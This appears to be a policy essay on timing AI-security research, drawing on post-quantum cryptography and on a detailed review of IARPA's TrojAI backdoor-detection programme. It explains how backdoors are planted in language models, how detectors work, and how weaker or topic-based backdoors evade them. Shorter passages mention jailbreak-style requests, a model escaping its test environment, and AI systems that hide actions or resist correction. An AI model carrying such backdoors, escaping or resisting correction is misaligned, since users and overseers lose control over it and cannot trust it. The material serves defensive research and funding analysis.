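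Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, describes AI risks as ranging from those already present to those nobody has yet seen. Automated hacking is now present, and officials could count incidents if agencies published the numbers. For risks nobody has yet seen, there are no incidents to count, so funders have to rely on laboratory experiments and arguments about how more capable systems would behave.

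It therefore makes little sense to demand the same standard of proof for every risk. A funder who insists on real incidents will only pay for research on threats that have already arrived. The opposite mistake is to accept any plausible story about the future, since such stories are easy to invent. A reasonable middle course is to ask what evidence to expect at this stage if the threat were real. For a risk that nobody has yet seen outside the lab, a well-designed experiment in which a model misbehaves is about the strongest evidence anyone could expect.

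### Whether arrival can be delayed

A programme can also meet its deadline if the threat arrives later. A threat that arrives a month later narrows the timing gap as much as research that finishes a month sooner.

AI companies have tried to gain time by restricting who can use their most capable models. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI delayed the release and within days offered vetted defenders a version of an older model that refuses fewer hacking requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026)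 reports that in November the company announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities.

Astra came out in September, so the public delay lasted about a month. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. In its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. These safeguards must make misuse harder for a casual attacker. A determined one can keep trying until a request gets through, although every attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice.

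Restrictions on closed models do not limit open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the lag of four to seven months AISI reported in July 2026 for two leading open models comes from two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

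Other estimates are broadly similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another model whose developer planned to release its weights, performed significantly below the newest frontier models in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). That result is consistent with a lag of several months.

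Adding four to seven months to Astra's release in September 2026 gives January to April 2027. Haigh, who put the lag at four to six months, expects open models with comparable hacking skills sometime in 2027, according to Help Net Security. These estimates could easily be wrong, since AISI warned that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. But even a much longer lag would end before a new three-year programme did.

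This lag runs from a closed model's release to the release of an open equivalent, so delaying the closed model can shorten it. If developers of open models keep the same pace, a one-month delay to Astra gives defenders who wait for the public release one month less with it before an open equivalent appears. Early access for vetted defenders avoids this problem, which may be the best argument for it.

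Many attackers don't need the best model. In the attacks behind the FBI's November alert, the most popular models came from DeepSeek's Flash family, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The FBI attributed their popularity to low cost, adequate skill and a lack of visible guardrails. Other attackers get around restrictions on frontier models by buying access from illegal resellers or using stolen access keys. These restrictions may still delay attacks on hardened networks, but they came too late to stop simpler automated attacks from becoming common.

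A more ambitious idea is to slow down AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since promised to seek a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 next year, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). His proposals cover human control, transparency, independent oversight and keeping AI away from bad actors, all of which could make AI safer without delaying its arrival.

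How long a slowdown would delay a threat depends on who takes part. Suppose the leading closed-model companies paused for a year but open-model developers did not. If the open developers kept up their pace, they would catch up in four to seven months and could then move ahead, so the next dangerous ability would arrive perhaps half a year late instead of a full year. The delay would be longer if open developers rely on the leaders' ideas and model outputs, because a pause would cut off the supply of both. An agreement that included open developers could delay the threat much longer, but it would need the cooperation of Chinese companies as well as American ones.

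An extra six months would help some defences much more than others. It would cut the three-year project's gap from 15 months to nine, but it could close the gap completely for a hospital that needs six months to replace old systems and set up proper backups. Much of what the NCSC wants organisations to do requires no new research. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said that the tools and standards for protecting the country already exist and that the urgency is new. The NCSC expects AI-driven defences to eventually become the best answer to automated attacks, but it also expects them to take time to mature. A delay of a few months would cover only a small part of that time.

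## When late research is still worth having

A defence that takes four years to build may well arrive after the first attacks. A sceptic could use this to argue against paying for slow research at all:

1. The results will come after the threat.
2. Late results have little value.
3. The money could buy something faster.

Anyone who accepts all three premises should want the government to spend the money elsewhere. The premise that the money could buy something faster depends on how a funder divides its budget between near and distant threats. The other two premises are about dates and harm, and cryptography offers the clearest government precedent for testing them.

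### Mosca's inequality

Online banking, messaging apps and software updates rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could factor such numbers efficiently.

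As far as anyone knows publicly, nobody has built a quantum computer big enough to break today's public-key encryption. But spies can copy encrypted data now and keep it until somebody does, which security agencies call "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Systems that must keep secrets for a long time therefore need new encryption well before the computer exists, as Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*.

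Mosca's inequality turns this into a simple test. Let $X$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $Y$ the number of years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and $Z$ the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. There is already a problem if

$$X + Y > Z.$$

Suppose a hospital needs five years to migrate, its records must stay secret for ten years, and the computer arrives in year 12. A record the hospital sends just before it finishes migrating must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who copied it can read it in year 12. So the hospital has a problem today, even though it will finish migrating seven years before the computer arrives.

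*A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) puts the real deadline at the computer's arrival minus the time the data must stay secret. Here that deadline is year 2, so the timing gap is 5 − 2 = 3 years.

Only the records the hospital sends in those three years, from year 2 to year 5, are vulnerable. Earlier records will have passed their ten years when the computer arrives, and the new encryption protects later ones. If the hospital finishes a year late, it exposes one more year of records, but those it sends afterwards are still safe. An organisation that fails Mosca's test therefore still has good reason to migrate quickly. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) builds on this idea by putting a cost on waiting, so that an organisation can decide which systems to move first.

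The answer varies a lot between organisations. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that payment-card data must stay secret for five to ten years and that a cloud-based system may take between a few months and two years to migrate. The longest of these estimates add up to 12 years, so even the slowest case would just pass the test if the computer arrived in year 12. Some US national security information must stay secret for 25, 50 or 75 years, so it would fail even if the government could replace all its encryption today.

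The calculation assumes somebody copied the data. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) considers what an attacker would have to spend on storage and quantum computing. These costs give spies a reason to choose their targets, so they probably won't read all the exposed data.

### What governments did about it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formally asked the world's cryptographers for replacement algorithms in December 2016, 22 years after Shor's paper. It published the first three standards in August 2024, after what NIST (2024) described as an eight-year effort. The standards cover "post-quantum" cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks from quantum ones.

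The standards are an actionable result, but they protect nothing until organisations implement them. NIST's final roadmap, published in October 2026, allows the old public-key methods at the user's own risk after 2030 and prohibits them under its standards after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). If everyone meets the 2035 deadline, the lead time from NIST's call to full protection will be about 19 years, with more than half of it coming after the standards were ready. This may be optimistic, since NIST notes that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years.

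Other governments have chosen similar dates, which techUK's *UK post-quantum cryptography* compares.

| Government | Most urgent systems | Wider migration |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | End of 2030 for agreeing secret keys; end of 2031 for digital signatures | 2035 |
| United Kingdom (advisory) | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | 2030 for high-risk uses in critical infrastructure | 2035 for medium-risk uses |
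| Australia (recommended) | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| Japan | — | 2035 for government agencies, in principle |

Part of the migration has gone quickly. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that by October 2025 most human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, used post-quantum encryption. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026) reports that the share had reached 73% by December 2026. Web traffic probably moved first because a few large companies can update the software at both ends of a connection.

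The rest is harder. An executive at the telecoms company Orange Business told The Korea Times that most organisations have no dedicated budget for the work and don't fully know where they use cryptography. In October 2026 GAO found that US federal agencies were also not adequately prepared and had not, for example, identified all their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). Some equipment may be impossible to update after purchase, and MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary.

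### When the computer might arrive

The biggest uncertainty in Mosca's inequality is $Z$, the time until a quantum computer can break today's public-key encryption. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* and put the chance of such a computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The experts chose broad ranges of probability, so the lower figures reflect a pessimistic reading of their answers about progress in quantum computing and the higher figures an optimistic one. The previous survey, reported in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), put the ten-year figure at 19–34%.

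If an organisation's secrecy period and migration time add up to ten years, the survey implies a 28–49% chance that it already has a problem. *GAUGE* (2026) treats Mosca's inequality as the special case in which the arrival date is certain. When the date is uncertain, the best policy is to migrate once the probability of arrival passes a threshold, which can be well below 50% if the data are valuable.

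The survey is fairly weak evidence for an exact date. Ivezic's review of the survey, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), points out that the number of respondents has fallen from 37 to 26 in two years and that none is based in China. The middle answer covers 30% to 70%, so two or three people changing their minds could noticeably move the average. Several important papers also appeared after the survey ended but before it was published. Ivezic runs a quantum-security consultancy and promotes his own way of tracking the threat, but these criticisms seem right.

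Another way to estimate the date is to calculate how large a quantum computer the attack would need, measured in qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. The usual benchmark is breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of public-key encryption. A 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) reduced this to less than a million, running for under a week. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives about 23,000 qubits and just over three days.

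The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it is for a different kind of qubit and assumes that one of the two main types of error never occurs. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a smaller machine with more demanding specifications may be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. Still, Gidney's estimate fell about twentyfold without anyone building anything, so a funder who tracked only hardware would have missed this progress.

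The survey's question may also be too strict. According to Ivezic, it asked about a computer that breaks RSA-2048 in under 24 hours. The week-long and three-day attacks would not count, but a spy agency would surely wait a week to read a rival's diplomatic cables. The first useful attack could therefore come before the date the experts were asked to forecast.

Waiting for a convincing demonstration of quantum factoring would leave little time to replace today's encryption. Cloudflare notes that the largest number a quantum computer has honestly factored is 15, but says that even by conservative estimates, quantum computers would break real encryption less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring. A ten-year migration to quantum-resistant encryption would have to start long before then.

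AI has made $Z$ harder to estimate. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to design an attack that needs under a billion uses of a resource-intensive basic operation, down from 2.7 billion in an influential earlier design. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that discoveries by AI companies affected some encryption now in use and added to a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'*, Reuters could not reconcile the two statements.

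Both statements could be true if the discoveries are serious but hard to use, though the public can't check this because the agencies haven't said what the discoveries are. Cloudflare, which had a private briefing, moved its migration deadline from 2029 to 2027. If an AI system finds a way to break current encryption on ordinary computers, $Z$ would have to mean the years until *any* computer can break it.

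AI could also weaken the replacement encryption. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), independent researchers said the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers still recommended migrating, but with systems that let organisations replace an algorithm quickly. That seems sensible, since the old encryption has a known weakness and the new encryption has only a possible one.

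By Mosca's test, NIST's standards came in time for some data and too late for other data. They came in time for a card payment made today over a post-quantum connection. But a government message from 2015 that must stay secret for 25 years has to last until 2040, by which time the surveyed experts think a quantum computer able to break the older encryption will more likely than not exist. If somebody copied that message, no standard published in 2024 can protect it. The standards can still protect a similar message sent today, so they are valuable even to a government that needed them ten years earlier.

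### Where the analogy with AI fails

Cryptographers had an unusually clear target because Shor's paper described the attack and showed which mathematical problems it would solve. NIST could therefore ask for algorithms that didn't rely on those problems. Nobody can describe an AI attack of 2036 in similar detail. The NCSC's 2025 forecast and TrojAI's original plan both went out of date within a few years.

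AI security also has no equivalent of the new standards for protection against quantum computers, which contain algorithms that experts have spent years trying to break and that any organisation can install. No comparable defence makes a chatbot impossible to manipulate, so the research may have to continue during and after the rollout of chatbots.

NIST spent eight years choosing its post-quantum standards, which was tolerable for a threat that was decades away when Shor described it. An eight-year process for AI security that began in January 2024, when AI-assisted scams were already common, would have been less than halfway through when attacks run largely by AI became common too.

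A safeguard that an AI company adds to its own chatbot can spread much faster than new encryption, which has to go into everything from web browsers to industrial machines. For such a safeguard, $Y$ could be close to zero once the research is finished.

Most AI attacks also have no equivalent of harvested data. A criminal with next year's model can't break into last year's version of a company's network. If nothing needs to stay secret, $X$ is zero and Mosca's inequality becomes $Y > Z$, which means the migration finishes after the threat arrives.

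There are some exceptions, and Mosca's reasoning applies quite well to them. Someone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model can keep the weights until better tools make them more dangerous. A safeguard for such a model has to be ready before the theft or release, which may be years before the misuse.

### How much a late defence loses

Nobody knows when a threat will arrive, so the sceptic's first premise is too definite. In a made-up example, a threat arrives in year 2, 5 or 10, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A programme that starts now delivers a protection in year 4 that halves any harm from then on. The protection is in time if the threat arrives in year 5 or 10, which has a probability of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

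Now suppose the harm *recurs*, so that once the threat arrives, it does one unit of harm a year until year 12. The table compares the harm the programme averts with the harm the same protection would avert if it were ready today.

| Threat arrives | Probability | Harm without protection | Averted if ready today | Averted if ready in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Year 5 | 0.3 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
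| Year 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 6.7 | 3.35 | 2.95 |

The second premise, that late results have little value, is false here. Waiting until year 4 reduces the benefit from 3.35 to 2.95 units, a loss of about 12%. Even in the bad case, where the threat arrives in year 2, the protection misses only two of the ten harmful years and averts four of a possible five units.

Late research has no value if the harm is a single irreversible event at the moment the threat arrives. In this case, a protection that is ready in time halves the damage. The programme has a 60% chance of being on time, so it averts an expected 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the damage, compared with 0.5 for a protection that is ready today. The 40% chance of being late therefore removes 40% of the benefit.

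The kind of harm also determines how much a funder should pay for speed.

| Protection ready | Chance of being in time | Recurring harm averted (units) | Share of one-off harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 2 | 1 | 3.35 if ready today | 0.5 |
| Year 3 | 0.6 | 3.15 | 0.3 |
| Year 4 | 0.6 | 2.95 | 0.3 |
| Year 6 | 0.3 | 2.40 | 0.15 |

Cutting the lead time from four years to three leaves the chance of being in time at 0.6, because the threat can't arrive between years three and four. For a one-off harm, the funder would pay for a faster programme and gain nothing. Cutting the lead time to less than two years raises the chance to 1. With recurring harm, a saved year is always worth something, and the cut from four years to three is worth 0.2 units.

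A real forecast wouldn't have such neat gaps between the possible dates, so finishing a month earlier would usually improve the odds of being ready before the threat arrives a little. How much depends on how likely the threat is to arrive during that month. A funder who thinks an irreversible harm will come either very soon or in more than a decade may gain little from shortening a five-year programme to four years.

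The 12% figure depends on the harm lasting until year 12. If target drift occurred and attackers moved on to something else in year 6, the delay would remove about 42% of the benefit, slightly more than in the irreversible case. The example also spreads the harm evenly over time. The delay would remove more of the benefit if the first wave of attacks did the most damage because nobody was prepared, and less if attacks grew every year.

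### Which threats are which

Automated break-ins are a fairly clear case of recurring harm. The attackers in the FBI's November alert exploit basic security mistakes and can try again next week on somebody else. A tool that reliably fixes those mistakes would still be worth having in 2029. The same is true of AI-written scams. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* says that in ordinary hacking, people can remove malware and patch a faulty program once they find it, whereas broken cryptography has no quick fix.

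A hospital can restore its computers from backups, but it can't make a leaked medical record secret again. The harm to that patient is irreversible, but the next patient still benefits from a late defence. Whether harm counts as recurring therefore depends partly on whether a funder is considering one victim or the whole country.

A quantum computer would permanently expose old encrypted messages, so encryption for long-lived secrets has to be upgraded first. It could also forge digital signatures, which show that a software update or document is genuine. Attackers can't start forging them until the computer exists, and even a late change to the signatures would prevent later forgeries. This may be why the US deadline for signatures is a year after the one for agreeing on secret keys.

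Once a dangerous open-weight model is released, nobody can recall the copies, so a better pre-release test is useless for that model if it arrives a month late. But people can keep using the model in attacks for years, and defenders can still patch the software those attacks target. Funders could reasonably want very fast research on release decisions while accepting a slower schedule for some of the defences.

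An engineered pandemic is harder to classify. It could kill so many people in its first months that a defence finished a year later would come too late to prevent much of the harm. But outbreaks can come in waves and a second attacker could copy the first, so quicker detection or a better vaccine would help even halfway through. People also disagree about how much AI would help someone make such a weapon, so both the probability and the timing of the threat are uncertain.

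Researchers disagree most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers and they can't stop it. Some think the first serious failure could be permanent, in which case an alignment method developed afterwards would have no value. Others expect a series of smaller failures that people can study and correct, so late research would keep much of its value. The model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026 was a failure people could learn from, but it is weak evidence about a much more capable system, which might hide its actions or resist correction.

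A funder can choose a schedule without settling this dispute. In the made-up example, a funder who thought the two views equally likely, and the research equally beneficial under both, would expect a four-year programme to lose about 26% of its value by being late. But a permanent loss of control would probably be far worse than a series of correctable failures, so most of the expected benefit would come from preventing it. The programme would then lose closer to 40% of its expected value, and the funder would have good reason to pay extra for an earlier result if that improved the chance of being in time.

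## When the threat changes while the research is running

A programme can finish on time and still deliver protection that few people need any more, if users have moved to a different technology or attackers to a different method. This target drift is different from lateness, which means that a defence reaches its users after the threat does. Drift can make a defence far less useful even when it arrives years before the first attack.

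A half-life gives a rough picture of what drift could do. If the relevance of a research result halves every two years, the share left after $t$ years is

$$2^{-t/2}.$$

If research loses half its relevance every two years, a quarter is left after four years, and each further year removes about 29% of the remainder. The two-year rate is invented, and real relevance surely doesn't fall so smoothly. But a decline anywhere near this fast would weaken the case for research that delivers late, because that case depends on the threat still being there when the defence arrives.

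TrojAI wasn't obviously late. By January 2026, Reese and colleagues had found no coordinated attack that used hidden triggers against widely deployed AI systems, even after people ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories. This is fairly weak evidence, since a good backdoor is hard to notice and the detectors can miss some. Still, if the deadline was the first known real attack, TrojAI met it. Its bigger problem was that the threat changed while the program was running.

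### From traffic signs to chatbots

IARPA gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to treat anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian. The model would otherwise work normally, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem.

TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models, because organisations often buy or download a model without seeing its training data. The programme began with image classifiers, partly because academics already used them to study attacks and could calculate how a small change to any pixel affects the model's answer. In the early rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and trained about half of the models to misread a sign when a coloured polygon appeared.

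In 2021 the teams moved on to text and had to inspect small language models that each did one job, such as judging whether a piece of writing was positive or picking out names. In the 2022 extension, they worked on more kinds of AI and had to repair backdoored models as well as find them. Later rounds covered malware detectors and agents that learn by trial and error.

Large language models then made the separate text jobs look dated, since one model could do all of them. TrojAI ran its first test round on large language models in April 2024, 14 months after Meta's release of LLaMA made the work possible. Building the test presumably took some of that time. The last round of any kind was in December 2024, so large language models featured in only the last nine months or so of about four and a half years of testing.

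### How the programme scored a detector

In each round, the teams received example models labelled clean or backdoored and used them to build a detector. They then sent their software to NIST, which ran it on hidden models using machines with no internet access. NIST also kept a reserve set of models, because a team could submit new software roughly every 12 hours and might otherwise have tuned its detector to the hidden test by trial and error.

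At first, the programme's main measure of success penalised confident mistakes heavily. Teams learned to cap their detectors' confidence, which improved their scores without helping them find more backdoors. The programme eventually switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks the models from most to least suspicious.

ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and random guessing scores about 0.5. Six backdoored and six clean models make 36 pairs, so a detector that ranks 27 of them correctly scores 27/36 = 0.75.

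But a perfect score doesn't give users a threshold for deciding whether a model is backdoored. A detector could rate every clean model at 0.01 and every backdoored one at 0.02 and still score 1.0. Someone who checked a single new model and got a rating of 0.015 wouldn't know whether to treat it as backdoored.

### Why bigger models are harder to inspect

The teams settled on two main ways to look for backdoors. One is weight analysis, which examines a model's weights without running the model. A team calculates summary figures for each part of the model, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, then trains a simpler program to tell clean models from backdoored ones using these figures.

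This can work very well on small models. A version from the International Computer Science Institute scored 0.99 in a round on malware detectors and checked them all in about ten minutes. On object detectors, which locate things in a picture, it scored 0.75 and took more than 34 hours.

Backdoors can be harder to detect in larger models. A small model needs most of its weights for its main task, so planting a backdoor forces changes that stand out. A large model with an easy task has many spare weights, and the backdoor can spread across them in changes too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. When researchers kept the data and the type of trigger the same, detection got worse as the models grew. Reese and colleagues warn that other differences between the models may explain part of the decline.

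A shortage of examples makes the problem worse. A larger model produces more summary figures, so the second program needs more labelled models to learn from, but larger models cost more to make. The teams had 1,656 models to train their detectors on for a March 2021 round on small text models, but only 12 for the first round on large language models.

The testers couldn't afford to train large language models from scratch, so they trained existing ones further. This made weight analysis easier, because a team could compare each model with the original and look for odd changes. A buyer who receives a model trained from scratch has no original to compare it with.

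The other approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the software starts with an arbitrary patch and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to push the model towards a wrong answer. If a small patch makes the model misclassify many different pictures in the same way, the model probably has a backdoor. This was arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's later rounds, but it requires a lot of computing power.

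Scanning time can rise very quickly with the complexity of the model's job. An object detector may report many objects in one picture, and the scanner has to consider which of them the trigger affects and how. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one such model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping the less promising possibilities.

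Text is harder to search because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so a two-token trigger has about 930 million possibilities and a three-token trigger has about 28 trillion. PICCOLO, another Purdue-led method, replaces each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The software adjusts these probabilities gradually, and the words that end up with high ones are the suspected trigger words. PICCOLO scored around 0.9 and took first place in two rounds on small text models.

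With a large language model, the searcher knows neither the trigger nor what it makes the model write. The Purdue-led team built BAIT, which looks for the planted response rather than the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce one fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the rest unusually predictable. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as an opening and checks whether the continuation is suspiciously predictable. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT scored 0.98 on average, against 0.61 for older methods the team had adapted to the task.

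BAIT is a clever idea, but it relies on the attacker choosing a fixed response. In October 2024 the testers introduced backdoors that made a model answer the question correctly and then slip into an advertisement for a fictional product. The model made up new advertisements to suit each question, so there was no single sentence to find. (The team credits BAIT with winning both of TrojAI's rounds on large language models, so it may have coped with this too.)

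Triggers can also be much vaguer than a word or phrase. Some testers planted backdoors that could be activated by any mention of a topic, such as computer science, regardless of wording. Listing every possible trigger of this kind is hopeless, which is a large part of why Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models.

### Perfect scores and weaker backdoors

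In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1.0. Although the hidden test contained only 12 models, the teams are unlikely to have all succeeded by luck, even with repeated attempts. If half of the models had backdoors, a detector that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score.

The more serious weakness is that the backdoors were "very easy to detect", as Reese and colleagues admit. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Planting the backdoor had exposed the model to these words together so often that it completed the phrase whenever it was given "mercury". A detector could find the backdoor by looking for text that the model had memorised unusually well.

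The testers later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. NIST had left these models out of the original test because it required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. The four detectors now gave very different results, and the worst did about as well as random guessing.

An unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker. If thousands of people use a model, or the attacker can try the trigger many times, the backdoor only has to work occasionally. An unreliable backdoor also requires less tampering with the training data. Attackers can therefore easily evade a detector that finds only reliable backdoors.

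However, weaker backdoors don't always escape detection. The testers ran a similar comparison for an August 2023 round on models that answer questions about a passage of text, using every detector the teams had submitted by March 2024. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, although the weaker backdoors were far less effective than the originals.

It isn't clear why the two rounds differed so much. The language-model detectors may have relied heavily on memorised phrases, and a weaker backdoor would leave fainter traces of them. But with so few models, a few mistakes can also change the score a lot. In a test with six backdoored and six clean models, rating one backdoored model below all the clean ones would lower a perfect score to 30/36, or 0.83.

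In another experiment, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute trained a simple test to detect from a language model's internal activity when a backdoor was active. They used a group of models whose triggers they already knew. The test scored 0.998 on average when the attacker's text had come straight after the trigger during training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, so both scores overstate how well the test would work in practice, but the gap between them still suggests that a minor change in how an attacker plants a backdoor can make it noticeably harder to detect.

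### The programme's own verdict

Reese and colleagues write that the growth of models to tens and hundreds of billions of parameters is "outpacing the defense development". TrojAI's largest models had nine billion parameters, so the programme never tested its detectors on anything close to the biggest models of its time. It also didn't cover advanced reasoning models or AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

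They also write that the programme felt as if it was "ending too soon", though they expected other DARPA and IARPA programmes to take over the work. The people who ran TrojAI had an obvious reason to say that the field needs more research. But they also had a reason to present the programme as a success, and they are candid about what it couldn't do. A longer TrojAI might well have produced better detectors for open-weight models, but it still couldn't have inspected the weights of closed models without the companies' help.

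Repairing backdoored models proved difficult too. IARPA became interested in repair because throwing away an expensive model is a waste if somebody can make it safe. The programme measured repairs with a score it called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $A$ is how often the trigger works and $C$ is the model's score on a test of its general abilities. A repair that removes the backdoor completely without lowering the test score scores 1. One that halves the trigger's success rate and keeps 96% of the test score scores 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. In a snapshot of the leaderboard for large language models, the best score was about 0.52.

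Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. A user might accept a partly successful repair to a film-recommendation system, but surely not to anything that controls a power station.

### What outlasted the image classifiers

The testing system carried over to the new technology better than most of the detectors did. NIST used the same basic setup for image classifiers in 2020 and large language models in 2024, running detectors in a standard software package on isolated machines and testing them on hidden models. It published the code, so another agency could copy the system.

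Some of the programme's rules also prepared for changes in the threat. For the official results, each detector had to be able to retrain itself on a new group of similar models. The testers gave teams fewer and fewer examples to learn from, to encourage methods that didn't depend on the details of one round. This may have helped, since a detector for agents that learn by trial and error scored 0.99 in one simulated world and 0.98 in a new one without any adjustment.

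The programme also left behind a collection of models. The testers made 19,264 for the rounds, about half of them with backdoors, and had about 28,000 more left over. Reese and colleagues say the collections have become a standard for research in the field, although fewer outsiders took part in the programme than IARPA had hoped. Researchers can still use these models to compare new detection methods with old ones. But the collection contains only 194 large language models, so good results on the rest are little evidence that a method would work on today's chatbots.

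The finding that untampered models can have weaknesses resembling backdoors may last longest. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In most rounds, these made up 4–14% of the clean models. In one text round, half of these misclassified models had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews. The researchers couldn't tell whether the data had given the models a real weakness or the detectors had performed poorly on unfamiliar material.

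They then searched for small patches that would make image classifiers misread traffic signs. They found such patches for both clean and backdoored models, but the patches generally worked less reliably than the triggers the testers had planted. Natural weaknesses are real but usually less severe than planted ones, at least in these models. There is much less evidence for large language models, because the programme mainly studied deliberate backdoors when it examined their internal behaviour.

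Clean models were also more likely to set off false alarms if their makers had trained them heavily to resist deceptive inputs. The pattern didn't appear in every round, and it doesn't prove that the training caused the errors. But it suggests that a defence against one kind of attack can make another kind harder to detect, which a funder would want to know before running separate programmes on the two.

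### GARD's tools

GARD, which DARPA announced in 2019, dealt with attackers who alter a model's input rather than the model itself, as with the sticker on the tank. DARPA said existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. GARD aimed for defences against broad categories of attack, so that attackers would not be able to get around them with a small change in method.

The programme produced new defensive algorithms, some of them with researchers at Google, but the results that anyone can use are mostly resources for building and testing defences. Armory is a testbed for evaluating defences in realistic scenarios. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox helps developers test and protect their models. APRICOT is a set of images for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors. Google Research contributed "test dummies", a collection of examples of common approaches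 to building a defence.

It is less clear what became of the tools that the Pentagon's AI office had received by March 2024. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon had requested $10m for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. Software needs updating as the programs around it change, so the tools' usefulness since then depends on whether somebody else has maintained them.

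DARPA gives no figures for how many people use the tools. The best evidence that they are still relevant is that drones and vehicles continue to rely on image recognition, and that DARPA set up SABER to test military AI of this sort. Armory and the toolbox could help with that kind of work, but APRICOT is unlikely to help anyone protect a chatbot from a cleverly worded request.

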